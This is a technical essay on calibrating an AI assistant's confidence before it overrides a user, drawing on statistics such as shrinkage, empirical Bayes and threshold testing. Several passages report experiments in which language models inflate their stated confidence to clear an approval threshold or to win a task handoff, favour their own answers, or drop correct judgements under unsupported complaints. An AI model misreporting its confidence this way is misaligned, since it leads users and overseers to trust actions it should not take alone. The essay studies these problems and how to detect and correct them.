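Reviewers would then check whether the assistant was right. Suppose they examine 400 disputes in which it reported 95% confidence and find that it was right in 272. The fitted map would lower 95% to 68% for disputes of this kind, so with a threshold of 90% the assistant would defer to the user. This single correction accounts for noise, the information in the user's objection and any general overconfidence. The company wouldn't have to estimate how reliable its users are or assume that their errors are independent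 of the assistant's.

However, the 68% is an average. If the assistant is right in 50% of disputes with accountants and 86% of those with other users, a map that ignores the user's profession will be wrong for both groups. Including more information in the map reduces this error but leaves fewer labelled cases for each combination of details. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a theoretical paper on how a person and a model can reach agreement, suggests a compromise. It requires predictions to be right on average for each combination of the model's current prediction and the person's most recent one, but not for every possible conversation.

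The closest experiment to this procedure is in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). It builds on an earlier result. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) showed that calibrating an AI separately for each level of a person's own confidence lets that person use its advice optimally. In each round of the experiment, the 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn at random and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess.

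The AI was calibrated overall, but in one group the researchers skewed the cards on display so that participants' confidence was often misleading. They then used data from 302 other participants to recalibrate the AI's confidence for each level of participants' confidence. With recalibration, participants made the best available final guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not their first guess had been the best one, though the evidence was weak for cases where it had not. Participants always made the final decision, so the experiment tested the AI's advice rather than overrides.

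Getting correct labels would probably be the hardest part. In the spreadsheet dispute, a reviewer with only a textbook would mark the assistant right, while one who had spoken to the accountant might mark it wrong. A recalibration map fitted to the textbook labels would raise the assistant's confidence in the cases where the user knew more. Reviewers need the facts the user had, or a later outcome that settles the question. They also need to record when both answers were wrong.

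Recalibration also needs a random sample of disputes, not only those that someone happened to follow up. In the breast cancer study, for example, a recalibration map fitted only to the alerts that radiologists accepted would be of little use for estimating how often the AI was right when radiologists continued to disagree, which is when an override would matter. A guarantee about the error rate also requires a minimum number of labelled cases above the threshold.

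The labels can go out of date as well. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a change in the number of candidates, the generator, the share of questions sent to reasoning or the type of task may require recalibration. Users who learn that the assistant can overrule them may also drop minor objections and dispute an answer only when they are sure, so the assistant would be right in a smaller share of disputes than the map predicts.

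## Overconfidence that selection does not cause

A recalibration map fitted to disputes lowers an AI's confidence to match its record, whatever made the confidence too high. Selection is only one possible cause. Training can leave a model overconfident about all its answers, models tend to rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own, and rewarding a model for acting without approval can give it an incentive to exaggerate its confidence. A company that knows the cause can sometimes remove it.

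### What training does to confidence

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In the second, called post-training, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base models had an average calibration error of 6.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning added 13.1 points, and the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, added another 2.7, even though accuracy rose by almost 5 points overall. In each of the three model families, the larger model's error grew at most about half as much as the smaller one's.

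*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence to training that rewards accuracy and ignores calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. The paper also cites Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in post-training tend to favor confident responses whether or not they are right.

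More training can repair some of the damage to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored well-calibrated confidence in a 4-billion-parameter model, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, by training it further on examples of correct answers. *BaseCal* (2026) instead corrects the tuned model's confidence with signals from its base version. Neither method is designed to correct the overconfidence that selection causes.

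### Judging its own answer

When an AI decides whether to override a user, it compares the user's answer with its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer changes when the answer appears to be its own. They showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. All figures in the table are averages in percentage points.

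| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Calibration error, base model | Calibration error, "own" answer | Calibration error, same answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.6 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 39.3 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 34.0 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

The researchers call this "ownership bias". On MMLU the models rated all four options for every question, so most of their "own" answers were wrong and not ones they would have chosen. When the researchers removed the options and showed one answer per question, the gaps were smaller but still averaged 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU.

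If an AI's confidence were 16 points too high but otherwise accurate, a 90% threshold would let it override users whenever its real chance of being right exceeded 74%.

A higher threshold can't fully correct the problem, because the bias is larger for wrong answers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches, then tested the patches. When the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. The bias was also much weaker for patches that another model had written, so a company that tests its assistant only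 on other models' answers could miss it.

In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model was almost perfectly calibrated when it couldn't see its first answer and overconfident by 21 points when it could, even when it received no advice. When the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model changed that answer about 75% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

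Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. As the table shows, this removed about half of the extra calibration error under P(True) and most of it for percentages. On the verbal scale, it made the tuned models better calibrated than the base models. But an error of 43 points for percentages is far too large for a threshold rule. Confidence in a question's four options should total 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% even when the answers were attributed to the user.

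A user's objection can instead lower a model's confidence. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on checking whether code met a list of requirements. A complaint without evidence lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right. The models withdrew 12.2% of their approvals of requirements that the code did meet, but only 0.02% when they recorded their assessment before seeing the complaint. This is another reason to use the confidence from before the objection, measured in a new conversation that presents the answer as the user's.

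### Rewards for clearing the threshold

Even an AI that has calculated its exact chance of being right may not report it. Developers can encourage truthful reports with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the real probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier score is the standard example. If r is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (r − y)². When the real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

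p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p. An AI with an 80% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.17 if it reports 90%.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show what happens when the AI also earns a reward for acting without approval and needs a reported confidence of at least t to do so. Developers could create such a reward by accident, for example by giving credit for finished tasks and none for asking permission. Let B be the reward, measured on the same scale as the Brier penalty. An AI whose real chance p is below t can report p and lose the reward, or report t and accept an extra penalty of (t − p)². Exaggerating pays whenever

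B > (t − p)².

With a threshold of 90% and a reward of only 0.04, the AI does better to exaggerate whenever p is between 70% and 90%. At 80%, a truthful report has an expected score of −0.16, while a report of 90% has one of −0.17 + 0.04 = −0.13. The AI would therefore report exactly 90% for every answer whose real chance of being right is in that range. If all chances between 70% and 90% were equally common, only 80% of these answers would be right.

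A company could raise the threshold to compensate. With a reward of 0.0025, a threshold of 95% would let through exactly the answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. But with a reward of 0.04, even a threshold of 100% would be too low, because the AI would do better to report complete certainty whenever its answer had more than an 80% chance of being right. For a threshold to screen out every answer with less than a 90% chance, the reward can't exceed (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01.

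An AI can learn to overstate its confidence without intending to deceive, because training favors whatever earns more reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under one common model of training, rewards push truthful confidence reports upward. They also note that training with only very small changes may never find the benefit of jumping to a sharp threshold. The "trilemma" in their title is that if some tasks are beyond an AI's reliable ability, it can't combine always choosing the most useful action, reporting its exact chance of success and acting without approval.

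### Evidence that models exaggerate

Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism with best-of-N selection. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote up to 32 answers to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, and the researchers calculated its confidence in each one from the token probabilities. A program then picked the answer with the highest sum of Brier score and reward for reaching the threshold. The researchers ran 540 combinations of reward, threshold, number of answers and random seed.

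On tasks where the model's real accuracy was below the 70% threshold, 18.6% of its confidence reports were within 10 points above the threshold when there was no selection. When the program picked from 32 answers and rewarded clearing the threshold, 65.8% were. Across all tasks, the largest reward made the average Brier penalty 41% worse than it was with no reward. The main findings held for two other open models.

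Without the reward, picking from 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. The selection program had access to the correct answers, so this result doesn't contradict the overconfidence that best-of-N selection caused in other experiments. The experiment confirms the arithmetic on real model outputs, but the researchers used the reward to select answers, not to train a model.

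Two other experiments gave language models a direct incentive to exaggerate their confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents competed for two places, which went to those that reported the highest confidence. Competition raised reported confidence by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) told a model its real chance of success on each task and rewarded it whenever a simulated user handed the task over. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Poor calibration can't explain this, because the model had been given the correct probability.

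### Separating the roles

Recalibration does not reliably fix exaggeration. A company could find that the AI is right 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and treat those reports as 80%. But if the company kept training the AI with the same reward, the AI would learn to report whatever confidence still cleared the threshold after the adjustment.

Lovén and colleagues propose splitting the system into an actor, which chooses the answer, and a critic, which reports how likely that answer is to be right. The critic's reward depends only on the accuracy of its report, so it gains nothing when the actor is allowed to act. The proposal requires a critic that knows everything relevant that the actor knows.

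A separate model can sometimes judge the actor's answers better than the actor can. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) compared an AI agent's stated confidence on difficult coding tasks with a score based on another model's token probabilities. The agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, barely better than chance, while the other model's score reached 0.825. A critic that sees the answer in a new conversation should also have less ownership bias.

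A truthful critic can still be wrong. Lovén and colleagues show that halving the noise in the critic's estimates roughly halves the share of cases it wrongly lets through, but cuts the extra Brier penalty to about a quarter. The critic can therefore score well while still letting many bad overrides through. Those overrides are also subject to the satisficer's curse.

### Telling the causes apart

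A company can look for each cause in a sample of disputes where it knows whether the AI was right. It should measure the AI's confidence and accuracy over all the disputes, then over only those that pass the threshold, and check how reported confidence is distributed near the threshold.

| Cause | All disputes | Disputes above the threshold | Reports near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General overconfidence | Confidence too high on average | Confidence too high | No extra cluster |
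| Selection on noisy estimates | Confidence about right on average | Confidence too high | No extra cluster |
| Reward for passing | Confidence too high where reports were raised | Confidence too high, mainly just above the threshold | Many just above, few just below |

Reports of low confidence help to distinguish the first two causes. When a model reports 10% confidence, it is right less than 10% of the time if it overstates its confidence everywhere, but more than 10% of the time if its reports are noisy, as in the earlier log-odds example. If the system picks the best of several answers, the company can also vary the number of candidates, since the gap between confidence and accuracy caused by selection should grow with more candidates.

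A cluster of confidence reports doesn't by itself show that a reward caused it. When Lovén and colleagues first asked Qwen to state its confidence in words, it reported 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. Models may tend to produce certain numbers regardless of the reward. A better test is to train two copies of the AI with different thresholds, such as 80% and 90%, and see whether the cluster moves.

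Several causes can be present at once. Suppose an assistant's confidence averages 70% over all disputes and it is right in 62%, a gap of 8 points before any selection. Among disputes above the threshold, its confidence averages 95% but it is right in only 75%, a gap of 20 points. Selection probably explains much of the extra 12 points, although ownership bias may add to them because it inflates confidence in wrong answers most. The company could measure confidence again in a new conversation, with the assistant's answer presented as the user's. If the gap over all disputes fell to 1 point and the gap above the threshold fell to 13, ownership bias would have caused most of the general overconfidence, and noise would explain most of the gap that remained above the threshold.

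## Shrinkage: pulling the estimate back before comparing it with the threshold

When noisy estimates cause an AI's overrides to fail too often, a company can shrink each estimate before comparing it with the threshold. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards the average for similar disputes, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about where to get the average and the amount of noise.

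### Deriving the correction

Let x be the true log-odds that the AI is right in a dispute, and y its estimate of them. Suppose that across comparable disputes x is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², and that y is x plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance e². The best prediction of x from y is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of y. The noise is independent of x, so the covariance is just s², and the variance of y is s² + e². The slope is therefore the reliability ratio,

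λ = s²/(s² + e²),

and the corrected estimate is

m + λ(y − m).

λ is 1 when there is no noise, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and close to 0 when the noise is very large, so the AI should then rely almost entirely on the average.

A company can correct the threshold instead of the estimate. If the corrected estimate has to exceed t, rearranging m + λ(y − m) > t gives

y > t + (e²/s²)(t − m).

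The second term is the extra margin the raw estimate needs. It grows with the noise and with the distance between the threshold and the average dispute.

Smith and Winkler proposed this correction for the optimizer's curse as a special case of a more general method, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length. In the general method, the decision-maker chooses between options using their posterior means, and neither the true values nor the noise has to be normally distributed.

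### The corrected threshold

In the earlier log-odds example, the true values and the noise both had a standard deviation of 1 and the average was 0, so λ is 1/2. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the formula gives a corrected threshold of 4.39, or a stated confidence of 98.8%.

A reported confidence of 98.8% is still slightly too low. The true log-odds again vary around their average, so the AI is right in only 88% of the disputes in which it reports that figure. To have a real 90% chance of being right, it has to report about 99.2%, which it does in about one dispute in 3,000.

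The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | λ | Stated confidence needed for a real 90% chance | Disputes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 1 in 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 94.5% | 1 in 180 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 99.9996% | Fewer than 1 in 10 million |

The rows for 0.5 and 2 correspond to the familiar and unfamiliar topics in the earlier example. After the correction, the AI almost never overrides users on the unfamiliar topics, where most of its overrides used to occur.

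In a simulation by titotal, some charity programs had estimates four times as noisy as others, the same ratio as in the table. Picking the program with the highest raw estimate meant choosing a noisy one 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the noisy programs saved almost twice as many lives, and shrinking every estimate by its own λ gave the best results.

Shrinkage calibrates the AI's confidence, but it can't restore information lost to noise. An AI that knew exactly how likely it was to be right would override in one dispute in 70. At λ = 1/2, the corrected rule misses nearly all of those cases, and only a more accurate estimate would recover them.

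### Learning the average and the spread from data

A company can use empirical Bayes to estimate m and s² from the same cases it wants to correct, instead of guessing them in advance. If the AI's reported log-odds have a variance of 2 across many disputes, and the company knows the noise has a variance of 1, then real differences between the disputes must account for the other 1, so λ is 1/2.

*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes the idea with a drug trial. The trial gives direct evidence about the drug, and earlier trials of closely related drugs give indirect evidence. In a dispute, the AI's confidence is the direct evidence and its record in similar disputes is the indirect evidence.

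James–Stein estimation, named after Willard James and Charles Stein, is the best-known method of this kind. For n estimates with noise variance e² and average ȳ, a common version replaces each estimate yᵢ with

ȳ + [1 − (n − 3)e²/Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²] (yᵢ − ȳ).

The expression in square brackets is an estimate of λ. For 100 disputes with a noise variance of 1 and a sum of squares of 198, it is 1 − 97/198, or 0.51. With four or more estimates, the shrunken estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the raw ones. This holds whatever the true values are, so they don't need to follow a normal distribution or any other.

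That guarantee covers the total error over all the disputes, but an override rule acts only on the few highest estimates. Suppose the AI has even odds of being right in 99 disputes and true log-odds of 5, a 99.3% chance, in one more. The bracketed factor is then about 0.22. If the AI correctly reports 5 for that last dispute, the correction lowers it to about 1.1, or 75%, and the AI defers in the only dispute where it should have overridden the user. *Confidently Comparing Estimates with the c-value* (2021) offers a way to check whether a shrunken estimate improves on the original for a given dataset.

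Tweedie's formula handles such exceptions better. Let p(y) be the density of the estimates, meaning how common each value of y is across all disputes. If the noise is normal with variance e², then

E[x | y] = y + e² × (d/dy) ln p(y).

To see why, write p(y) as the average over all true values x of the normal density φ(y − x). Differentiating φ with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/e², so the slope p′(y) equals p(y) × (E[x | y] − y)/e². Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives the formula.

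The formula doesn't contain the true values. Where higher estimates are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If p is normal, the result is again m + λ(y − m). But if one dispute in a hundred has true log-odds of 5, the estimates form a small second hump near 5. The density is almost flat at the top of that hump, so an estimate of 5 stays close to 5.

Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the formula to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins and studies it as a correction for cases selected because their estimates were the largest. Geneticists use it on gene variants that stand out in large scans. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes one procedure, which starts by dividing the range of estimates into equal-width bins to estimate p.

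The estimate of p has to be accurate where the AI would override, which is where cases are scarcest. If one dispute in 3,000 reaches the corrected threshold, a company with 30,000 disputes on record has about ten cases for estimating the slope there. It would probably have to assume a smooth shape for the density, and the answer would depend partly on that assumption.

### Measuring the noise by asking again

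All these methods need the noise variance e². One way to estimate it is to ask the AI for its confidence twice in each dispute, in separate conversations. If the errors in the two reports are independent, the reports share only the true value, so their covariance is s² and their correlation is λ. For example, if the reported log-odds have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, λ is 1/2.

Averaging repeated reports also reduces the noise. With four reports, the noise variance falls to a quarter, which raises λ from 0.5 to 0.8. The AI then needs an average report of 94.5% instead of a single report of 99.2%, and it can override in one of every 180 disputes instead of one in 3,000.

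Asking again overestimates λ when the reports share errors. Suppose the real differences have a variance of 1, errors shared by all the reports on a dispute have a variance of 0.75, and errors that change from one report to the next have a variance of 0.25. The shared errors raise the correlation between reports to 1.75/2, or 0.875, although the true λ is 0.5. Using 0.875, the company would correct a report of 95% to about 92% and allow the override, when the correct figure is about 79%. Averaging the reports doesn't remove the shared errors, so even an unlimited number of reports would raise λ only to 1/1.75, or 0.57.

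Rewording the question or asking a different model may change some of the shared errors, but only checked outcomes show how large those errors are. When a logistic regression uses the AI's reported log-odds to predict whether the AI was right, the slope is slightly below λ and reflects both kinds of error. Policy-aware calibration needs labelled cases for the same reason.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

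Hu and Tang also tested shrinkage on their systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. These systems classified questions (the TREC dataset) and messages from bank customers (Banking77), and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Most rewrites did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the ones they would replace, depending on the model and task. This matters because the right amount of caution depends on how good the average proposal is. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, s² the variance of the true effects and e² the variance of the noise. If the candidates' errors are independent, the system should adopt the best one only if its measured gain exceeds

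−μe²/s².

This is the corrected threshold from above, with t = 0 and m = μ. For a 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, Hu and Tang's trial runs gave μ = −7.2 percentage points and s = 7.2 points for later rewrites. With 16 test questions, the noise might have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the threshold would be 8.9 points. One question in 16 is worth 6.25 points, so a new version would have to win by at least two questions. With 256 questions, the noise's standard deviation would be a quarter as large and the threshold would be about 0.6 points.

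Hu and Tang also used shrinkage to correct the total gain that a system reported after 19 rounds. Each system estimated its own λ from the variation in its candidates' scores, after subtracting the part due to noise. Hu and Tang then compared the reported gains with gains on separate questions. In the table, "typical error" means root-mean-square error, and all figures are in percentage points.

| How the system estimated its gain | Average overstatement, 16 questions | Typical error, 16 questions | Average overstatement, 256 questions | Typical error, 256 questions |
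|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test scores | 10.8 | 15.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Its own scores after shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64 questions never used for selection | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

With 16 questions, shrinkage removed almost all of the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still poor. Their typical error was 10.7 points, while the real gain averaged only 6.2. With 256 questions, there was little overstatement to correct, and shrinkage made the typical error slightly larger.

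Errors in both directions also partly cancel in the average of 0.7. Depending on the model and task, the corrected gains were between 8.5 points too low and 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage took away too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real. It took away too little on the other two tasks, because the current instructions had been lucky on the test questions. That luck affected every candidate's measured gain, so the error doesn't show up in the spread among the candidates.

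Improving the decisions was harder than improving the reported estimates. When the researchers examined each decision alone, with fresh test questions, simply keeping the best-scoring version ("greedy" acceptance) lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision with 16 questions. A rule based on shrinkage, with μ and s taken from trial runs, raised it by 0.28 points, mainly because it accepted changes 8% of the time instead of 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, much the same as under greedy acceptance.

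The advantage disappeared over whole runs. Systems that used the shrinkage rule with 16 questions ended 2.1 points below the greedy ones, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. A rule that chose a version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, also within the range of chance. Hu and Tang suggest this may be because the systems reuse the same test questions in every round, so a version accepted by luck has an inflated score that later versions must beat. Greedy acceptance may therefore already impose an implicit threshold.

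Disputes with users are more like the isolated decisions, because luck in one dispute doesn't raise the threshold for the next. That favors shrinkage for overrides, but the isolated results come from an exploratory part of the study with few independent runs.

### Whether anyone can justify the prior

Hu and Tang could use extra questions to measure the true effect of a rewrite. Charity evaluators can seldom measure true effects, and they have argued for years about whether shrinkage is usable when they can't.

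Christian Smith (2019) drew on about two and a half years as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He thinks the optimizer's curse is a serious problem for charities whose effects are poorly understood, and that the Bayesian correction is often unrealistic for those same charities because any particular prior is very hard to defend. His example is mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where most infections are light. The case for it extrapolates from a study of an area with much heavier infections, using a series of discounts that he doubts anyone can choose reliably. He accepts that Bayesian methods are technically correct and work when people can quantify everything that matters.

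GiveWell's position is close to his. In a 2011 post, it argued that estimates need a Bayesian adjustment but that a reasonable one can rarely be calculated explicitly. It has cut the estimated benefits of deworming by hand, multiplying them by 0.13. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell concedes that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the curse are right, because it typically doesn't observe the true values.

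A defender of the Bayesian approach replied under Christian Smith's essay that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. The reply has some merit, because using the raw estimate also means choosing a prior, one in which every true value is equally plausible, however extreme. Few people would defend that prior for an AI's log-odds. But that is not a reason to choose any particular prior instead, and Hayashi (2025) found that the results of such corrections depended significantly on the prior and on further assumptions about its parameters. Hayashi used Efron's method to avoid some of those assumptions.

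Christian Smith favors options that look good under more than one model, and a defender of the correction can likewise repeat it with every plausible prior. The table shows the results for a dispute in which the AI reports 99% confidence. The columns give the AI's chance of being right in a typical dispute of the same kind, for m = −1, 0 and 1. The true log-odds again have a standard deviation of 1.

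| λ | Typical chance 27% | Typical chance 50% | Typical chance 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 69% | 82% |

If the company is sure that λ is about 0.8, it can allow the override without settling the argument about the average. It can likewise refuse if λ is about 0.2. The decision depends on the prior only in the middle row, and a cautious company would defer there. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in this test. Requiring an option to look good under most models is itself a threshold, so the satisficer's curse applies to the number of favorable models.

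Some corrections don't use priors. The parametric bootstrap, which Gelman and his coauthors studied alongside hierarchical Bayes, generates artificial data from a fitted model, repeats the selection on them and measures how much the selection inflates the result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, instead resample the test questions to correct the top scores on AI leaderboards. In tests that used half the questions to produce the ranking and the other half to check it, their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the questions repeatedly so that no question that influences the choice of a prompt is also used to grade it.

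These methods suit a model or prompt with hundreds of scored answers. A single dispute has only one, so there is nothing to resample. Resampling a collection of past disputes could show how inflated the AI's confidence in its overrides is on average, but it couldn't identify which override to distrust.

Christian Smith's objection is strongest for disputes that resemble few earlier ones or whose outcome nobody learns. It is much weaker for routine disputes about code or spreadsheet formulas, where a company can collect thousands of cases, check a sample and estimate the prior from the results.

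### Which disputes to average over

The average m has to be the average for disputes, unless the AI accounts for the user's objection separately. Suppose an AI is typically right on 95% of all questions, and it reports 90% confidence in an answer before the user objects. With λ = 1/2, shrinking towards the average for all questions raises the estimate to about 93%, which on its own would make the AI more willing to override. The AI must then apply the odds rule, which lowers the estimate to about 59% if the user is right 90% of the time. Alternatively, the company can skip the odds rule by starting with an estimate that already accounts for the objection and shrinking it towards the average for disputes.

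Narrower groups of disputes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If a company has checked only 25 disputes with accountants, the AI's measured accuracy in them could easily be 20 points off. Shrinkage can help here too, by pulling the group's average towards the average for all disputes. Suppose the AI was right in 30% of those 25 disputes and in 50% of all disputes, and that its true accuracy varies between professions with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The sampling error for 25 cases is also about 10 points, so λ is 1/2 and the best estimate for accountants is 40%. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* covers Smith and Winkler's version of this, in which the average is uncertain too and the estimates move partly towards their own mean.

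Hu and Tang also tested the shrinkage rule with borrowed values of μ and s. When the values came from a different model on the same task, the rule still beat greedy acceptance by 0.88 points per isolated decision with 16 questions. With values from a different task, the advantage was 0.60 points, and the rule did no better than an ordinary significance test that used no prior. For overrides, this suggests that an average from an older version of the assistant may be more useful than one from another subject, though the evidence comes from small models and a few tasks.

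Shrinking towards the wrong average can also make an AI far too deferential. Suppose an AI is usually right in a certain kind of dispute, with true log-odds that average 2 (an 88% chance) and λ = 1/2. It should override the user whenever it reports about 94% or more, which happens in 29% of these disputes. If the company instead shrinks the AI's estimates towards 50%, its record over all disputes, the AI has to report at least 99.2% to override, which happens in only 2.5% of these disputes.

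If a wrong override counts as a loss of 9 and a wrong deferral as a loss of 1, this excess deference causes a loss of about 70 per 1,000 disputes. In the earlier example, where the AI was right only half the time, using no shrinkage also causes a loss of about 70 per 1,000 compared with always deferring. The harm from excess shrinkage is harder to notice, because users who get their own way on a wrong formula have little reason to complain to the company.

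## Testing the threshold on past overrides, and choosing milder actions

Shrinkage requires a company to estimate the average dispute and the amount of noise, but the company can avoid both estimates by testing the threshold on past disputes. It collects disputes in which the AI's confidence passed the threshold, finds out who was right, and counts the AI's mistakes. If the AI made few enough mistakes, the company permits overrides above that threshold. The test works whatever made the confidence too high, but it needs many checked cases, and there are few when the AI is rarely confident enough to override.

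### How many cases a test needs

Let α be the highest selective error the company will accept, and let δ be the risk it will take of approving a threshold whose error rate is above α. Suppose the company fixed one threshold in advance, checked n disputes above it, and found that the AI was right in all of them. If the true error rate were α, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − α)ⁿ, and with a higher error rate it would be smaller still. The record is good enough when

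(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which rearranges to n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

If the company wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of overrides fail, it sets both α and δ to 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the company needs 59 cases without a mistake. If the AI made mistakes, the company needs more cases and can use the binomial distribution to calculate how many.

| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two |
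|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a company that collects only the minimum will reject many good thresholds. If the true failure rate is 2%, well within a 5% limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 overrides is only 30%.

Companies also seldom know in advance which threshold to test. Suppose a company tries 20 thresholds that are all slightly too low, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes would be 64% if the results were independent. (It is lower in practice, because a case above 95% also counts towards the test at 90%.) Choosing the threshold with the cleanest record is the optimizer's curse again, with thresholds as the options. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds G, so that

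n ≥ log(δ/G) / log(1 − α).

With 20 thresholds, the minimum for a 5% limit rises from 59 to 117.

A company can avoid this increase by choosing a threshold on one set of cases and testing only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) did this for a system that checks answers to mathematics problems by translating them into the proof language Lean. In 20 random splits of the data, a threshold passed the separate test 12 times, while none ever passed with the Bonferroni correction.

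Another method tests several thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be divided among the thresholds. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a version that starts with the highest threshold and skips any with too few cases to pass even with a perfect record.

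If a company wants a separate threshold for each topic, it must still divide δ among the topics, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) does. With five topics and a 5% limit, each topic needs at least 90 cases without a mistake. All of these guarantees hold only if the test cases played no part in choosing the thresholds. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) used the same data to set some thresholds and measure their errors, so it presents its error bound as a screening aid without a formal guarantee.

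### A guarantee that rarely takes effect

The risk δ covers the whole procedure, including the times when the test approves nothing. Balaji studied the effect of this when labelled cases are scarce. He collected about 37,000 graded reasoning traces (written solutions) from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. He scored the traces with five signals of correctness, including token probabilities and a probe, and tried to find thresholds above which the error rate stayed within a limit. For each model he had only 67 to 158 labelled school mathematics problems, about as many as an expert might grade by hand. He redrew this sample 1,000 times.

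The standard test tried up to 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 10%. For a 10% error limit, it needed at least 51 cases above the threshold, even if none were mistakes. Balaji also set each model's error limit at three quarters of its overall error rate, so that accepting every answer would exceed the limit. With these limits, the test approved a threshold in at most 10% of draws for 15 of 21 combinations of model and signal. On average it accepted 5% of answers.

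Balaji says a test "fires" when it approves a threshold. A valid test satisfies

P(fire and error > α) ≤ δ.

Dividing both sides by P(fire) gives the risk that matters to someone who is about to use an approved threshold:

P(error > α | fire) ≤ δ / P(fire).

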